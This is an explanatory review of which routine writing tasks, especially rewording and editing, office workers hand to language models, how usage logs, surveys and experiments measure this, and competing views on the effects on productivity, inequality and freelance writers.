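# Handing Rewording and Other Routine Writing to Language Models: Which Tasks Are Delegated, and What It Does to Work

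## What rewording by machine is, and how its effects are measured

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in response to written instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two well-known products that run on them. Office workers use these products for a lot of ordinary writing, and one of their most common requests is to edit text they already have. Most of that editing is rewording, which means changing the wording, tone, length or language of a text while trying to keep its content.

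A manager types an email to a colleague: "You missed the deadline again. I need the figures by noon." Before sending it, she pastes it into a chatbot and asks for something politer. The chatbot returns "I noticed the figures haven't come through yet. Would you be able to send them by noon?" The new version is politer, but it also changes the message slightly. It drops the complaint that the colleague has missed a deadline before, and it turns an order into a question. Asking for a one-page version of a twenty-page report changes the content more, because most of the report has to be cut and the model determines which parts.

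The manager is a made-up example, but real workers describe the problem. *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work* (Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues, 2025) surveyed staff at a large technology company. One respondent complained of asking only for a grammar fix and having "got back the paragraph with changed meaning".

### How a model rewords a text

A language model asked to reword a text normally generates a whole new one, including the sentences that needed no change, whereas a spell-checker only marks the words it cannot match. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the instruction, the pasted text and the words already produced. Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser* that such a model cannot move back to insert or delete text as a human writer does, so after a wrong word it can only add more. Diab built a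 small experimental model that edits with a cursor, and other researchers have trained models to output only the parts that change.

A model can write out a whole text again without altering the parts that are correct. In Diab's tests, the ordinary rewriting model was better than the cursor model at leaving correct text alone. Unwanted changes seem to come more from a tendency to make prose smoother. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) addresses over-correction, in which a model that should repair only errors also changes correct sentences to make them more fluent, even when the instructions are careful.

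Their remedy is to have one model correct the same sentence eight times, count how often each edit appears, and keep only the edits that reach a set number of votes. A missing article has more or less one repair, so most of the eight versions contain it. Many different edits can make a sentence smoother, so these differ between versions and get too few votes. A worker who asks once gets the necessary and optional edits mixed together.

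### Tasks, automation and augmentation

Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as answering email, interviewing an applicant or writing up a policy. The US Department of Labor keeps a catalogue, O\*NET, of the tasks that belong to each occupation. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), sets out the standard model. For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine and picks the cheaper. One task can't replace another, because the firm needs all of them. On a car assembly line, for example, welding the chassis does not make up for leaving out the brakes. Similarly, a personnel officer whose emails now take no time still has to interview applicants.

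*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes recent theory, by Garicano, Li and Wu among others, on which tasks can be separated from a job. In this theory, AI can take over a task that has little to do with the rest of the job, leaving the worker with a narrower one, but a job whose tasks depend closely on each other can stay whole. Proofreading a finished brochure looks easy to separate, while replying to an angry client looks harder, since whoever writes the reply has to know what went wrong with the order.

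Writers on the subject distinguish automation from augmentation in different ways. For economists such as Restrepo (2025) and his co-authors, automation means that machines take over a task workers used to perform, while augmentation means that technology makes workers more productive in tasks they keep. Anthropic (2026), which publishes regular reports on how people use Claude, uses software to sort conversations into five types by how the user works with the model. Two types count as automation: "directive" conversations, in which the user gives an instruction and takes the result, and "feedback loops", in which the user mostly passes results back until the thing works. Conversations count as augmentation when the user refines a text together with the model, asks it to check work, or asks it to explain something.

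The two definitions can classify the manager's email differently. She gave one instruction and took the result, so the form of the conversation suggests this is probably automation. But she also decided to write to the colleague, chose what to demand, and read the new version before sending it. If the task is "deal with the late figures", she still does it, only faster, and an economist could fairly call that augmentation. The disagreement comes from how narrowly the task is defined. A figure for the share of AI use that is "automation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

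### What can change

Delegating a piece of writing means giving all or part of it to a model and using what comes back. This can have several effects, which do not necessarily rise or fall together.

Time is the obvious effect to measure, and it should include the minutes spent instructing the model and checking its answer. A study that stops timing when the text appears will leave these minutes out. Quality is harder to measure because it depends on who judges. A grader who sees only the reworded version of a manager's email may well rate it higher than they would have rated the original, without knowing that a complaint has disappeared. The quantity of text can change as well. If a page takes almost no effort to produce, people may write more pages, and somebody has to read them. The division of work can also change, since a firm may hand a specialist's work to a colleague with a chatbot,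 or keep the specialist and expect more of her.

Changes in skill are the slowest of these effects to appear. Someone can go on completing a task for years while losing the ability to do it unaided, and a study that examines only finished texts will not detect this loss.

### Experiments

The most direct way to measure a tool's effect is to choose at random who can use it. Any large difference between the two groups is then probably due to the tool, not to the kind of person who likes new software. In one such experiment, published by Noy and Zhang in 2023, 453 college-educated professionals wrote press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails, tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes each. Some of them could use ChatGPT. The researchers compared how long the two groups took and what grades their work received.

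This control makes the experiments artificial. No client was waiting for the press release, and the writer did not have to live with the consequences of the email. A half-hour session also can't show what people do in their fourth month with a tool. More than 70 percent of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed concern simple, well-defined tasks. Their review classifies a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four criteria: specialist knowledge, unclear goals, dependence on other tasks, and need for context. Drafting a generic email counts as simple. Experiments therefore cover routine rewording better than most kinds of office work, but it would be a mistake to apply their results to the whole job. The results also become outdated quickly. Noy and Zhang tested GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the models now in use.

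Field experiments also assign access to the tool at random, but inside real firms. The widest in the review, by Dillon and colleagues, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large companies and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office software. Such studies capture ordinary working weeks, with their interruptions and meetings, but in less detail. Dillon and colleagues tracked time spent on email and documents, but did not assess the quality of the emails or whether strong and weak writers fared differently. Experimenters also control who has access to the tool but not who uses it, and the two groups still write to each other. If workers with the assistant send longer emails, their colleagues without it spend more time reading them, which slightly distorts the comparison.

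Occasionally an outside event substitutes for random assignment. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 to study what programmers produced without the tool. They could not tell who had used ChatGPT beforehand, or who got round the ban by disguising their location.

### Usage logs

Usage logs are records of what people typed into an AI product, which software then sorts into categories. For its March 2026 report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February and matched them to O\*NET tasks. That sample is far larger than any survey's, and the logs contain people's actual requests rather than their recollections of them.

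A major weakness of usage logs is that a product's users are not representative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) measures the gap by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of jobs. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4 percent of American employment, so the logs over-represent them about nine times. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations, less than a tenth of their share of employment.

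The source of the logs matters when researchers use them to study jobs. Yin and Ogut rebuilt a published measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI and related it to employment. When they replaced Anthropic's consumer data with data from its business customers, the estimated relation changed sign, even though they kept the method, the employment data and the ratings of AI's abilities fixed. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not remove the bias. Weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce removes part of it, but not the difference between, say, accountants who use Claude and accountants in general. No representative data exist to measure that difference.

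Logs also miss what happens outside the session. A log shows that the manager received a politer email, but not whether she sent it. A translator who has lost her commissions to a model doesn't appear in its logs, because she types nothing into it. Yin and Ogut therefore argue that logs capture how AI helps its users more directly than how it replaces workers. Even that help is getting harder to track. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June report that chat transcripts no longer give the full picture, because more and more sessions are long jobs in which the model carries out many steps after one instruction.

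### Surveys and payroll records

Surveys can reach people who never use the tools, and they let researchers ask about motives, which logs don't record. National surveys do this with proper samples, but according to Yin and Ogut, a single round often has too few respondents to reveal much about any one occupation. Smaller surveys provide more detail but are less reliable. Brachman and colleagues recruited through more than 80 internal message channels at one company. Of the 380 people who began their first survey, 216 finished it, and most of those who gave up did so when the questions about use became detailed. The replies are excellent for learning what people ask for and what annoys them, but a poor basis for estimating how common anything is. Estimates of hours saved are also less reliable because respondents have to compare the week they just worked with an imagined week without the tools.

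Payroll and other administrative records show whom firms employ and what they pay, without relying on anyone's memory, and no other source measures employment as directly. But they don't show which workers use chatbots, so researchers substitute an exposure score, a prediction of how much of an occupation's work a model could do. A score built from usage logs has the same bias as the logs. Interest rates and hiring trends also affect employment, and their effects can be hard to separate from those of AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on labour, adds that even hours, earnings and job changes are measured imperfectly, and that AI use is harder to observe.

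### The vendors' own data

The companies that sell language models can best see how people use them, but they have a commercial interest in what the data show, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to release. In June, OpenAI (2026) opened the Economic Research Exchange, which lets selected researchers use its tools and data for agreed projects. OpenAI picks the projects, and the researchers must follow its data rules and go through a review process. Privacy is a good reason for some of these restrictions, because people paste sensitive information into chatbots.

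There is also some evidence of pressure on what OpenAI publishes. In December 2025 the magazine *WIRED*, citing four unnamed people, reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* excerpts the story and OpenAI's reply that it has only widened the team's scope. The economist Tom Cunningham was one of those who left. His current employer, METR, lists him in the staff profile *Tom Cunningham* as a co-author of OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote in an internal message that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. These allegations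 rest on anonymous sources and one leaked message, and they do not show that any published figure is wrong.

How much to trust a vendor's figure depends on what it measures. A count of conversations that involve editing is probably accurate for that product's users. A success rate deserves more suspicion, because in Anthropic's reports Claude itself judges whether a conversation succeeded. Outsiders can correct some published numbers, as Yin and Ogut did when they reweighted Anthropic's data to match the workforce, but they can't correct for results that a company decides not to publish.

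## Which tasks workers hand to language models

### ChatGPT on personal accounts

ChatGPT probably has more users than any other chatbot, so its logs are a natural place to start. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals sign up for themselves. They excluded users under 18, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and deleted conversations. A language model sorted one message from each conversation into a category, and no researcher read the messages. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" makes no sense alone.

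One sorting instruction was to decide whether a message was probably part of someone's job, and the example of a work message was "rewrite this HR complaint." By that test, 27 percent of messages in June 2025, about 716 million a day, were work messages. Writing accounted for about 40 percent of these, followed by practical guidance at 24 percent and technical help, which includes programming, at just over 10 percent.

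"Writing" here covers five kinds of request. From most to least frequent, they are editing or critiquing a text, composing messages, translating, producing an argument or summary, and writing fiction. Chatterji and colleagues count editing, translation and summaries as changes to text the user supplied, and these make up about two thirds of messages in the writing category.

The two-thirds figure covers private messages as well as work ones, and it includes critiques, where the user may want comments rather than a new version. If writing at work divides in the same way, a little over a quarter of all work messages on these accounts are requests to work on an existing text. This is a rough estimate, though Microsoft's logs give a similar figure.

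Writing fell from 36 percent of all ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later. The number of writing messages still more than tripled, because total messages grew more than fivefold.

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), making written and visual materials was still the leading use at work in the first quarter of 2026, but its share shrank as more specialised tasks such as health documentation grew. OpenAI's regularly updated *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September, still shows writing as a more common topic at work than outside it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, such as editing, coding or an analysis. Outside work, the largest category is asking for information.

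All these figures cover accounts that individuals manage. They exclude both the versions that employers buy and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most consumer ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work, so a product that people use mainly for work shows more clearly which tasks workers delegate. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Copilot Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and estimates that 82 to 89 percent of its use is for work.

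The Microsoft team used 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 to study current use, and 5.3 million prompts from 1 June to 22 September 2025 to study the trend. It compared a third sample, 105,000 whole conversations also from February, with the O\*NET task catalogue. All three samples exclude educational institutions and customers whose data must stay within Microsoft's European boundary. As at OpenAI, a language model did the sorting. For the first two samples, it classified one randomly chosen prompt per conversation, with three others from the same conversation as context.

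Almost a quarter of the February prompts were requests to edit text. General questions for information were the next most common specific request, at about 10 percent. Editing is the main part of a broader category that Counts and colleagues call "content refinement". Content refinement and information inquiries together account for nearly 60 percent of prompts.

Workers ask language models to produce new text much less often than to refine existing text. Counts and colleagues sorted users into twenty occupational groups by job title, and in every group refinement had a larger share than generation, usually by more than two to one.

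| Occupational group | Refining text (%) | Producing new text (%) | Asking for information (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate and property management | 38 | 11 | 30 | 0 |
| Marketing and advertising | 35 | 15 | 26 | 2 |
| Government and public administration | 34 | 13 | 29 | 2 |
| Customer support | 32 | 10 | 29 | 2 |
| Legal and compliance | 32 | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Human resources and administration | 31 | 12 | 28 | 5 |
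| Content creation and journalism | 31 | 11 | 34 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 28 | 13 | 31 | 1 |
| Engineering and architecture | 19 | 8 | 39 | 10 |
| Software development and IT | 17 | 7 | 37 | 20 |

Journalists and content creators, who write for a living, devote the same share of their prompts to refining text as personnel and administrative staff do. This fits the idea that rewording is a small chore in most office jobs and the main job of few people.

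The figure for software staff is low partly because it is a share of their prompts, and a fifth of those prompts are about programming. A software developer could send as many emails for polishing as an estate agent does and still have a much lower percentage.

Between June and September 2025, content refinement rose from under 22 percent of prompts to 28.5 percent, while information inquiries fell from 38 to 33 percent. The share for producing new text stayed flat. Counts and colleagues interpret this as people moving from using the chatbot as a search engine to working on documents with it. They may be right, but the shares would also change if the summer brought in different users, or if people searched as much as before and also did more editing. Counts and colleagues warn that 114 days is a short period.

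### ChatGPT bought by employers

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and administer for their staff. They measured each organisation six months after it adopted the product, and a classifier sorted every message into one of 60 task categories.

More than half of the people who used a language model in a given week asked it for documentation or technical writing at least once, and nearly half asked for help with technical digital work. Many also asked it to draft messages, give an overview of a topic, research a market, or help with a legal or financial question. Use is more concentrated when measured by the number of messages sent to the model. Documentation, technical digital work and drafting messages make up large shares of the total, whereas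 legal and tax questions come from many workers but need few messages each.

These categories can't show how much of the work is rewording, because they divide writing by kind of text, such as documentation, messages or marketing copy. Apart from translation, none of the writing categories separates changing a text from composing one. The manager who wanted her email about late figures made more polite would presumably count under messages, along with someone who had ChatGPT write an email from scratch.

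The Enterprise logs have better information on who the users are, since many accounts come with a job title. Managers and directors make up about 24 percent of weekly users at the average firm, and early-career staff and trainees only 7 percent. But the early-career users send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active colleague at their firm. Analysts and people in marketing and communications also send more than average, while executives send fewer.

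These figures don't show whether juniors are more eager than their bosses to start using the tool. Chatterji and colleagues know how many managers were active but not how many managers each firm employs, and job titles are missing for some users. A high message count also doesn't necessarily mean that someone has handed over more work, since a trainee might need five attempts where an experienced colleague needs one. The firms that buy the tool are also unusually large. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with 424 for companies that had not adopted.

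### What workers say about their own tasks

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers directly, adding questions about AI to a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that reaches about 5,000 people each round. They pooled four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, covering roughly 14,000 workers. The respondents come from a commercial panel of paid participants, so the researchers weighted the answers to match official statistics on demographics, employment and occupation.

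Workers can't go through thousands of possible tasks in a questionnaire, so Bick and colleagues had each worker type in a job title, matched it to an occupation, and looked up the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O\*NET. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

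In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job. Adoption is highest for work with information. Among people whose job includes reading documents to gather technical information, 61 percent use AI for that task, and the rate for preparing research reports is almost the same. The rates for designing computer systems, analysing data and developing marketing plans are all above 50 percent. None of the workers who drive trucks to work sites or collect specimens from patients reported using AI for those tasks.

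AI use at work also varies by occupation. About 87 percent of computer and information research scientists use it, compared with 80 percent of public relations specialists, 80 percent of chief executives, and under 8 percent of receptionists.

### Why the logs and the survey disagree

Editing is one of the main uses of AI in OpenAI's logs, but workers rarely reported it in the Bick survey. Over 15 percent of ChatGPT chats have the O\*NET label "Edit written materials or documents", compared with 0.1 percent of all the uses reported in the survey. This task accounts for about half of the total disagreement between the two sources, measured by squared differences.

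Bick and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how O\*NET describes work. Its tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation. Only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list editing as a separate task. Everyone else edits as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report, drafting a legal document or writing up research. When a lawyer has ChatGPT tighten a clause, that work falls under drafting a legal document in O\*NET. But the classifier has only the text of the chat, which typically doesn't show that the user is a lawyer, so the closest label is "edit written materials."

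Other plain-sounding labels, including those for gathering information and designing computer systems, collect chats in the same way. In the three sets of chat data that Bick and colleagues examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the ten largest tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use, compared with 22 percent in their own survey.

A second difficulty would remain even with perfect labels. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of all chats as

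c = (ω × a × n) / C

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the proportion of the people doing it who use AI for it, n is the number of chats it takes each time, and C is the total number of chats. Suppose two tasks are equally common and half the workers use AI for each, but one takes a single chat and the other takes four. The second will have four times the share in the logs, with no difference at all in how many people have adopted AI for it. Rewording might well be a task with a large n. People do it in small pieces, an email here and a paragraph there, and often ask for another version.

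The label problem can't be the entire explanation, because the share of editing also differs between logs. The Microsoft data in this comparison come from a 2025 study by Tomlinson and colleagues of Copilot, Microsoft's public chatbot, where only 1.6 percent of use falls under editing. Counts and colleagues used a nearly identical classification method on the Copilot that comes with office software and found that editing was 22 percent of what users were trying to do. In Anthropic's consumer data, the figure is 3.7 percent. The share therefore depends heavily on the product and on the people and documents around it. Someone with a half-finished report open will ask for different things from someone who has opened a chatbot in a browser.

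The logs are the better guide to how often people hand over rewording, because rewording is an activity and the logs record activities. Bick and colleagues accept this and suggest that a list of basic activities would suit chat data better than O\*NET does. Earlier rounds of their own survey asked about such activities and also found that writing was the most common.

The logs are a poor guide to which occupations use AI. A researcher who classifies a chat as editing and assigns it to the occupations that list editing as a task will attribute to editors requests that came from lawyers, analysts and personnel officers. Several studies of AI and employment have used occupation shares calculated this way. This error adds to the one Yin and Ogut measured, which arises because a product's users don't resemble the workforce.

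### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues call current AI use "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers use AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70 percent do in only about one in six. Adoption exceeds 20 percent for two out of five tasks. It exceeds 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and no task reaches 70 percent. Where nearly everybody in an occupation uses AI, it is because different people use it for different parts of the job.

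People who do similar work differ a lot in how much they use AI, with some using it for most of their tasks and others for none. The task a worker is doing accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it, and adding age, sex, race and education barely raises that figure. Accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44 percent.

One possible reason is that using AI for one task teaches people to use it for others. Workers who were already using it six months earlier now use it for about 0.4 more tasks than recent starters. Because enthusiasts may simply start earlier, Bick and colleagues predicted each worker's AI use on their other tasks from how much other people used it for those tasks. When use on a worker's other tasks was 10 percentage points higher, the worker was 5.4 to 7 points more likely to use AI for the task in question.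 This supports the learning explanation, as long as people inclined towards AI don't also end up with AI-friendly tasks within their broad occupation. If the explanation is right, people who start by having AI polish their emails will go on to use it for other tasks.

The most interesting result for routine writing is probably that clerical occupations fell furthest short of their predicted AI use. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with the use predicted by an exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. Fewer than 8 percent of receptionists used AI, against a predicted 54 percent. The figures were 17 percent against a predicted 61 for medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 30 against 61 for customer service representatives, and 27 against 56 for data entry keyers.

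Bick and colleagues suggest several causes that their data can't separate. Confidential records, compliance rules and fixed procedures may keep AI out of this work. Clerical workers may also have fewer of the technical skills that help, or gain less from finishing early. Some of the tasks where people use AI less than the score predicts support the first group of causes. Only 8 percent of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do so, and only 15 percent of those who prepare health or medical documents. By contrast, chief executives and other workers with a lot of say over how they do their jobs use AI more than the score predicts.

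The Copilot table includes only people who use Copilot. Personnel and administrative staff in the table devote 31 percent of their prompts to refining text, but this doesn't show how heavily these occupations as a whole use it. The table leaves out, for example, a secretary who isn't allowed to paste a patient's letter into a chatbot, or has never tried to.

### How much of a task goes to the model

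Adoption rates count a person who has one sentence checked a week the same as a person who hands over every report. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a more detailed survey. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed American adults between 10 and 19 July. Ipsos recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which avoids some of the bias of volunteer panels. The survey covered ten common tasks drawn from O\*NET.

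In the survey, 20 percent of workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, with 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents (5.7 percent) and keeping records (5.3 percent). Epoch AI points out that AI replacing people on particular tasks doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost a job. The colleague who used to do the analysis may have been glad to get rid of it, or may now have too little to do. The survey can't distinguish these cases, because it asked the workers who used to hand over the tasks and not the colleagues who did them.

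Workers who use AI for a task usually have it do only part of the work. Among people who perform a given task, the share using AI for it ranges from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing computer systems or software, with reading work documents at 39 percent. The share who have AI do most or all of the task is 10 percent for designing systems and below 7 percent for each of the other nine tasks.

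Fewer than 7 percent of the people who analyse data have AI do most of the analysis, yet 7.1 percent of all respondents say that AI has taken over analysis they once passed to someone else. Both figures can be true if they describe different groups of people. A sales manager who used to send spreadsheets to an analyst, and now gives them to a chatbot, may not count data analysis among her own tasks. She may also be answering for her team. If so, people hand AI more of the work they used to pass to others than of the work they do themselves.

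Workers reported using 66 percent of AI outputs with minor changes or none, though they used only 6 percent of all outputs completely unchanged. They reported revising 27 percent more extensively and heavily reworking or mostly redoing another 5 percent.

The 66 percent is not a reliable success rate, since a worker who is short of time may accept a text because it reads well. The manager's softened email would probably count as used with at most minor edits, although it no longer included the complaint about earlier deadlines. Epoch AI warns against treating the amount of editing as a measure of quality, and found no consistent relation between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

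Workers said a task took less time in 37 percent of cases where AI did part of it, and in 53 percent of cases where AI did most or all of it. Handing over more may save more time, but workers may also hand over more when they're in a hurry or when AI does the task well.

About one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before, and the proportion is much the same whether AI does a little or a lot of the task. Epoch AI suggests that dealing with the tool may slow people down, or that they may choose to spend longer so they can do more of the task or do it better. Someone who asks for an email to be reworded, for example, might spend the extra time giving repeated instructions to fix one sentence, or polishing a message they would previously have sent as it was.

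### What the counts agree on and what they miss

The sources dispute how to label tasks but agree on several findings. Writing is the most common use, or close to it, whenever researchers count activities. Where the categories allow a comparison, people ask for changes to existing text more often than for new text. Most users hand over parts of a task and do the rest themselves. Use also varies widely among people in the same job, so an average for an occupation describes few of its members.

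What the sources miss differs from one to the next, and the gaps don't cancel out.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues on consumer ChatGPT | Messages on personal accounts, up to mid-2025 | Accounts that employers pay for; most of the traffic is private |
| Counts and colleagues on Copilot Chat | Prompts at firms with Microsoft's software | Use through buttons inside Word and Outlook; education; European customers with restricted data |
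| Chatterji and colleagues on ChatGPT Enterprise | Messages by kind of text and job title | Whether a text is new or reworded; how many staff never log in |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers who use AI for the main tasks of their occupation | Tasks outside the top ten; editing within larger tasks; use that people don't notice |
| Epoch AI | How far AI goes in ten common tasks | Other tasks; differences between occupations, for which the sample is small |

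Use inside Word and Outlook matters most for rewording, because much of what the built-in functions do is shorten, summarise and rephrase. Copilot can summarise an email thread within Outlook without the user opening a chat, for example, and Counts and colleagues excluded this kind of use from their data. Bick and colleagues, who ran the survey, note that people may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound. The best work logs and the best survey therefore probably undercount the simplest rewording, by an amount that nobody has measured.

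The other large gap in the usage logs is non-users. More than half of American workers did not report using generative AI for their job in May 2026. Their absence matters less for finding out which tasks people hand over than for finding out who hands them over, which has to be learned mainly from surveys.

People also move between products. An employee whose firm provides Copilot may still paste a difficult letter into a personal ChatGPT account because she prefers its style or doesn't want her employer to have a record of the letter. Her letter will be counted in the consumer data as one work message among hundreds of millions, and her firm's logs will understate how much she uses language models. None of these five sources tracks the same person across products.

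The long agent jobs that Anthropic mentions also distort the counts, because ten messages fixing one paragraph count for more than a single instruction that produces a whole report. OpenAI's consumer figures exclude Codex. Anthropic's data on what outputs people ask for and how much they leave to the model are more useful here than a list of tasks.

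## Four views of what this does to work

Logs and surveys show what people hand to language models, but they give much less evidence on whether workers, employers or readers end up better off. Economists, journalists and people who write for a living hold four main views on this. Some expect the tools to raise output and help weak writers most. Some expect the rest of the job to absorb the gains. Others think people who sell text are losing their livelihoods, and still others think both the texts and the writers are getting worse. Several researchers hold more than one of these views.

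### Help for weaker writers

Autor (2024), a labour economist at MIT, makes the broadest case for optimism in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He defines expertise as the knowledge or competence that a task requires, and argues that it earns a good wage when it is both necessary and scarce. Older software could only follow explicit rules, so it took over filing and calculation and made the judgement of highly educated professionals more valuable. Language models can learn from examples to do things whose rules nobody can write out, such as making a persuasive argument. Autor concludes that AI could help people with a sound basic training do some of the work that only doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals do now. He presents this as something society could achieve, not as a forecast.

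A site engineer may know exactly why a delivery failed and still write a muddled report about it. She can give a model the facts and have it write them up clearly. A colleague who already writes well needs this help less and mostly saves time. Both produce more, and the gap in quality between their reports narrows, an effect researchers call levelling.

The main evidence that AI levels performance in writing comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in which participants wrote press releases and delicate emails. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger groups this experiment with studies of customer-support agents, consultants and people with different levels of education as the basis of a popular "great equalizer" story, but questions whether narrower performance gaps mean less inequality.

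Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, argue that AI can lower the skill a task requires, besides augmenting or automating the task. They call this simplification. In their model of the labour market, a worker's output on a task depends on the time spent, the productivity of each hour, and how well the worker's skills match what the task requires. Simplification helps people who fell short of the requirement more than people who already met it, so lower-skill workers can compete for jobs that were closed to them. In the model, this is the main reason wage inequality falls. The result is a projection, and it depends on ratings of AI's abilities that language models helped to produce.

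Even the optimists attach conditions. Autor compares AI to an instructional video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful to someone who knows how to handle live circuits but dangerous to an amateur. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares the experiments and finds that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplied expertise the weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good. Results were worse, or the gap widened, when users had to judge what to accept. Polishing an email is probably one of the reliable tasks, as long as the model also keeps the meaning intact.

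Noy and Zhang's findings raise a more awkward objection, because most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. If everyone submits ChatGPT's text, their grades will converge whether or not anyone writes better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this practice "passive pasting" and say it points to automation, not learning. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, also found that differences between education groups persisted in a follow-up exercise without AI.

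A defender of levelling can reply that employers pay for the report, not for what its author could have done alone. But a good report may no longer earn a premium once everybody can produce one. Autor himself fears a future in which "no one is an expert because everyone is an expert". Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, add that levelling may be temporary, since in many versions of their model inequality falls as the technology improves and then rises again.

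### Savings that dissolve in the job

Suppose someone spends a tenth of her forty-hour week on writing that a model can help with, and the model halves the time it takes. An experiment on that writing would find that she works twice as fast, but she would save two hours a week.

She also has to instruct the model and check its answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows how this limits the gain. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and the assisted version takes P minutes to specify, L minutes of waiting and V minutes of checking, the speedup can't exceed

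H / (P + L + V)

however good the text is. A twelve-minute email that takes one minute to request and three to check, with no waiting, can get done at most three times as fast. Engineers know the principle as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits the speed of the whole.

A worker who finishes her emails early usually doesn't go home early, and her employer has no immediate reason to pay her more. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to administrative records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. They explained this by modest time savings and weak "pass-through" of the gains to workers' pay. The economist Daron Acemoglu likewise expects modest productivity gains spread over decades.

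Other research supports individual steps of the argument. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that document drafting is among the activities with the largest time savings, but that the average saving across all tasks is small. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which workers saved time with no detectable change in their mix of tasks. Noy also accepts part of the argument. Winn (2023) quotes him in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* as expecting smaller speed gains in real work, where people have to check facts and write the prompts.

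Humlum and Vestergaard have since retitled their paper *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, and they now stress that employers are reorganising tasks and that some adopters are moving into better-paid occupations. They still find no effect on average pay or hours. The new title suggests that work changes well before pay does, while the old one suggested that not much was happening. Their records stop in December 2024, so it isn't yet clear from them whether the effects are small or just delayed.

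Their method may also miss some losses, because it compares people who use chatbots with people who don't. If a firm stops commissioning its newsletter because the office staff now write it with a chatbot, the freelancer who wrote it loses the work whether or not she uses AI herself. The comparison won't detect a loss that falls equally on users and non-users.

### Replacement of people who sell text

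The newsletter is one chore among many for the office staff, but it is what the freelancer sells. Her client used to pay her because he couldn't write it well or quickly enough himself, and with a model he now can. The levelling argument therefore applies to the client too, but his gain hurts the freelancer he used to hire.

Cheaper text could still create more work for writers if clients wanted much more of it. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could expand massively if its price fell, but they are less sure about advertising and communication. If demand for copy doesn't grow, clients will need fewer people to write it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* reports that content writing was a prominent use of ChatGPT while freelance postings for it declined sharply. It suggests that client demand may be weaker for work people readily do in ChatGPT.

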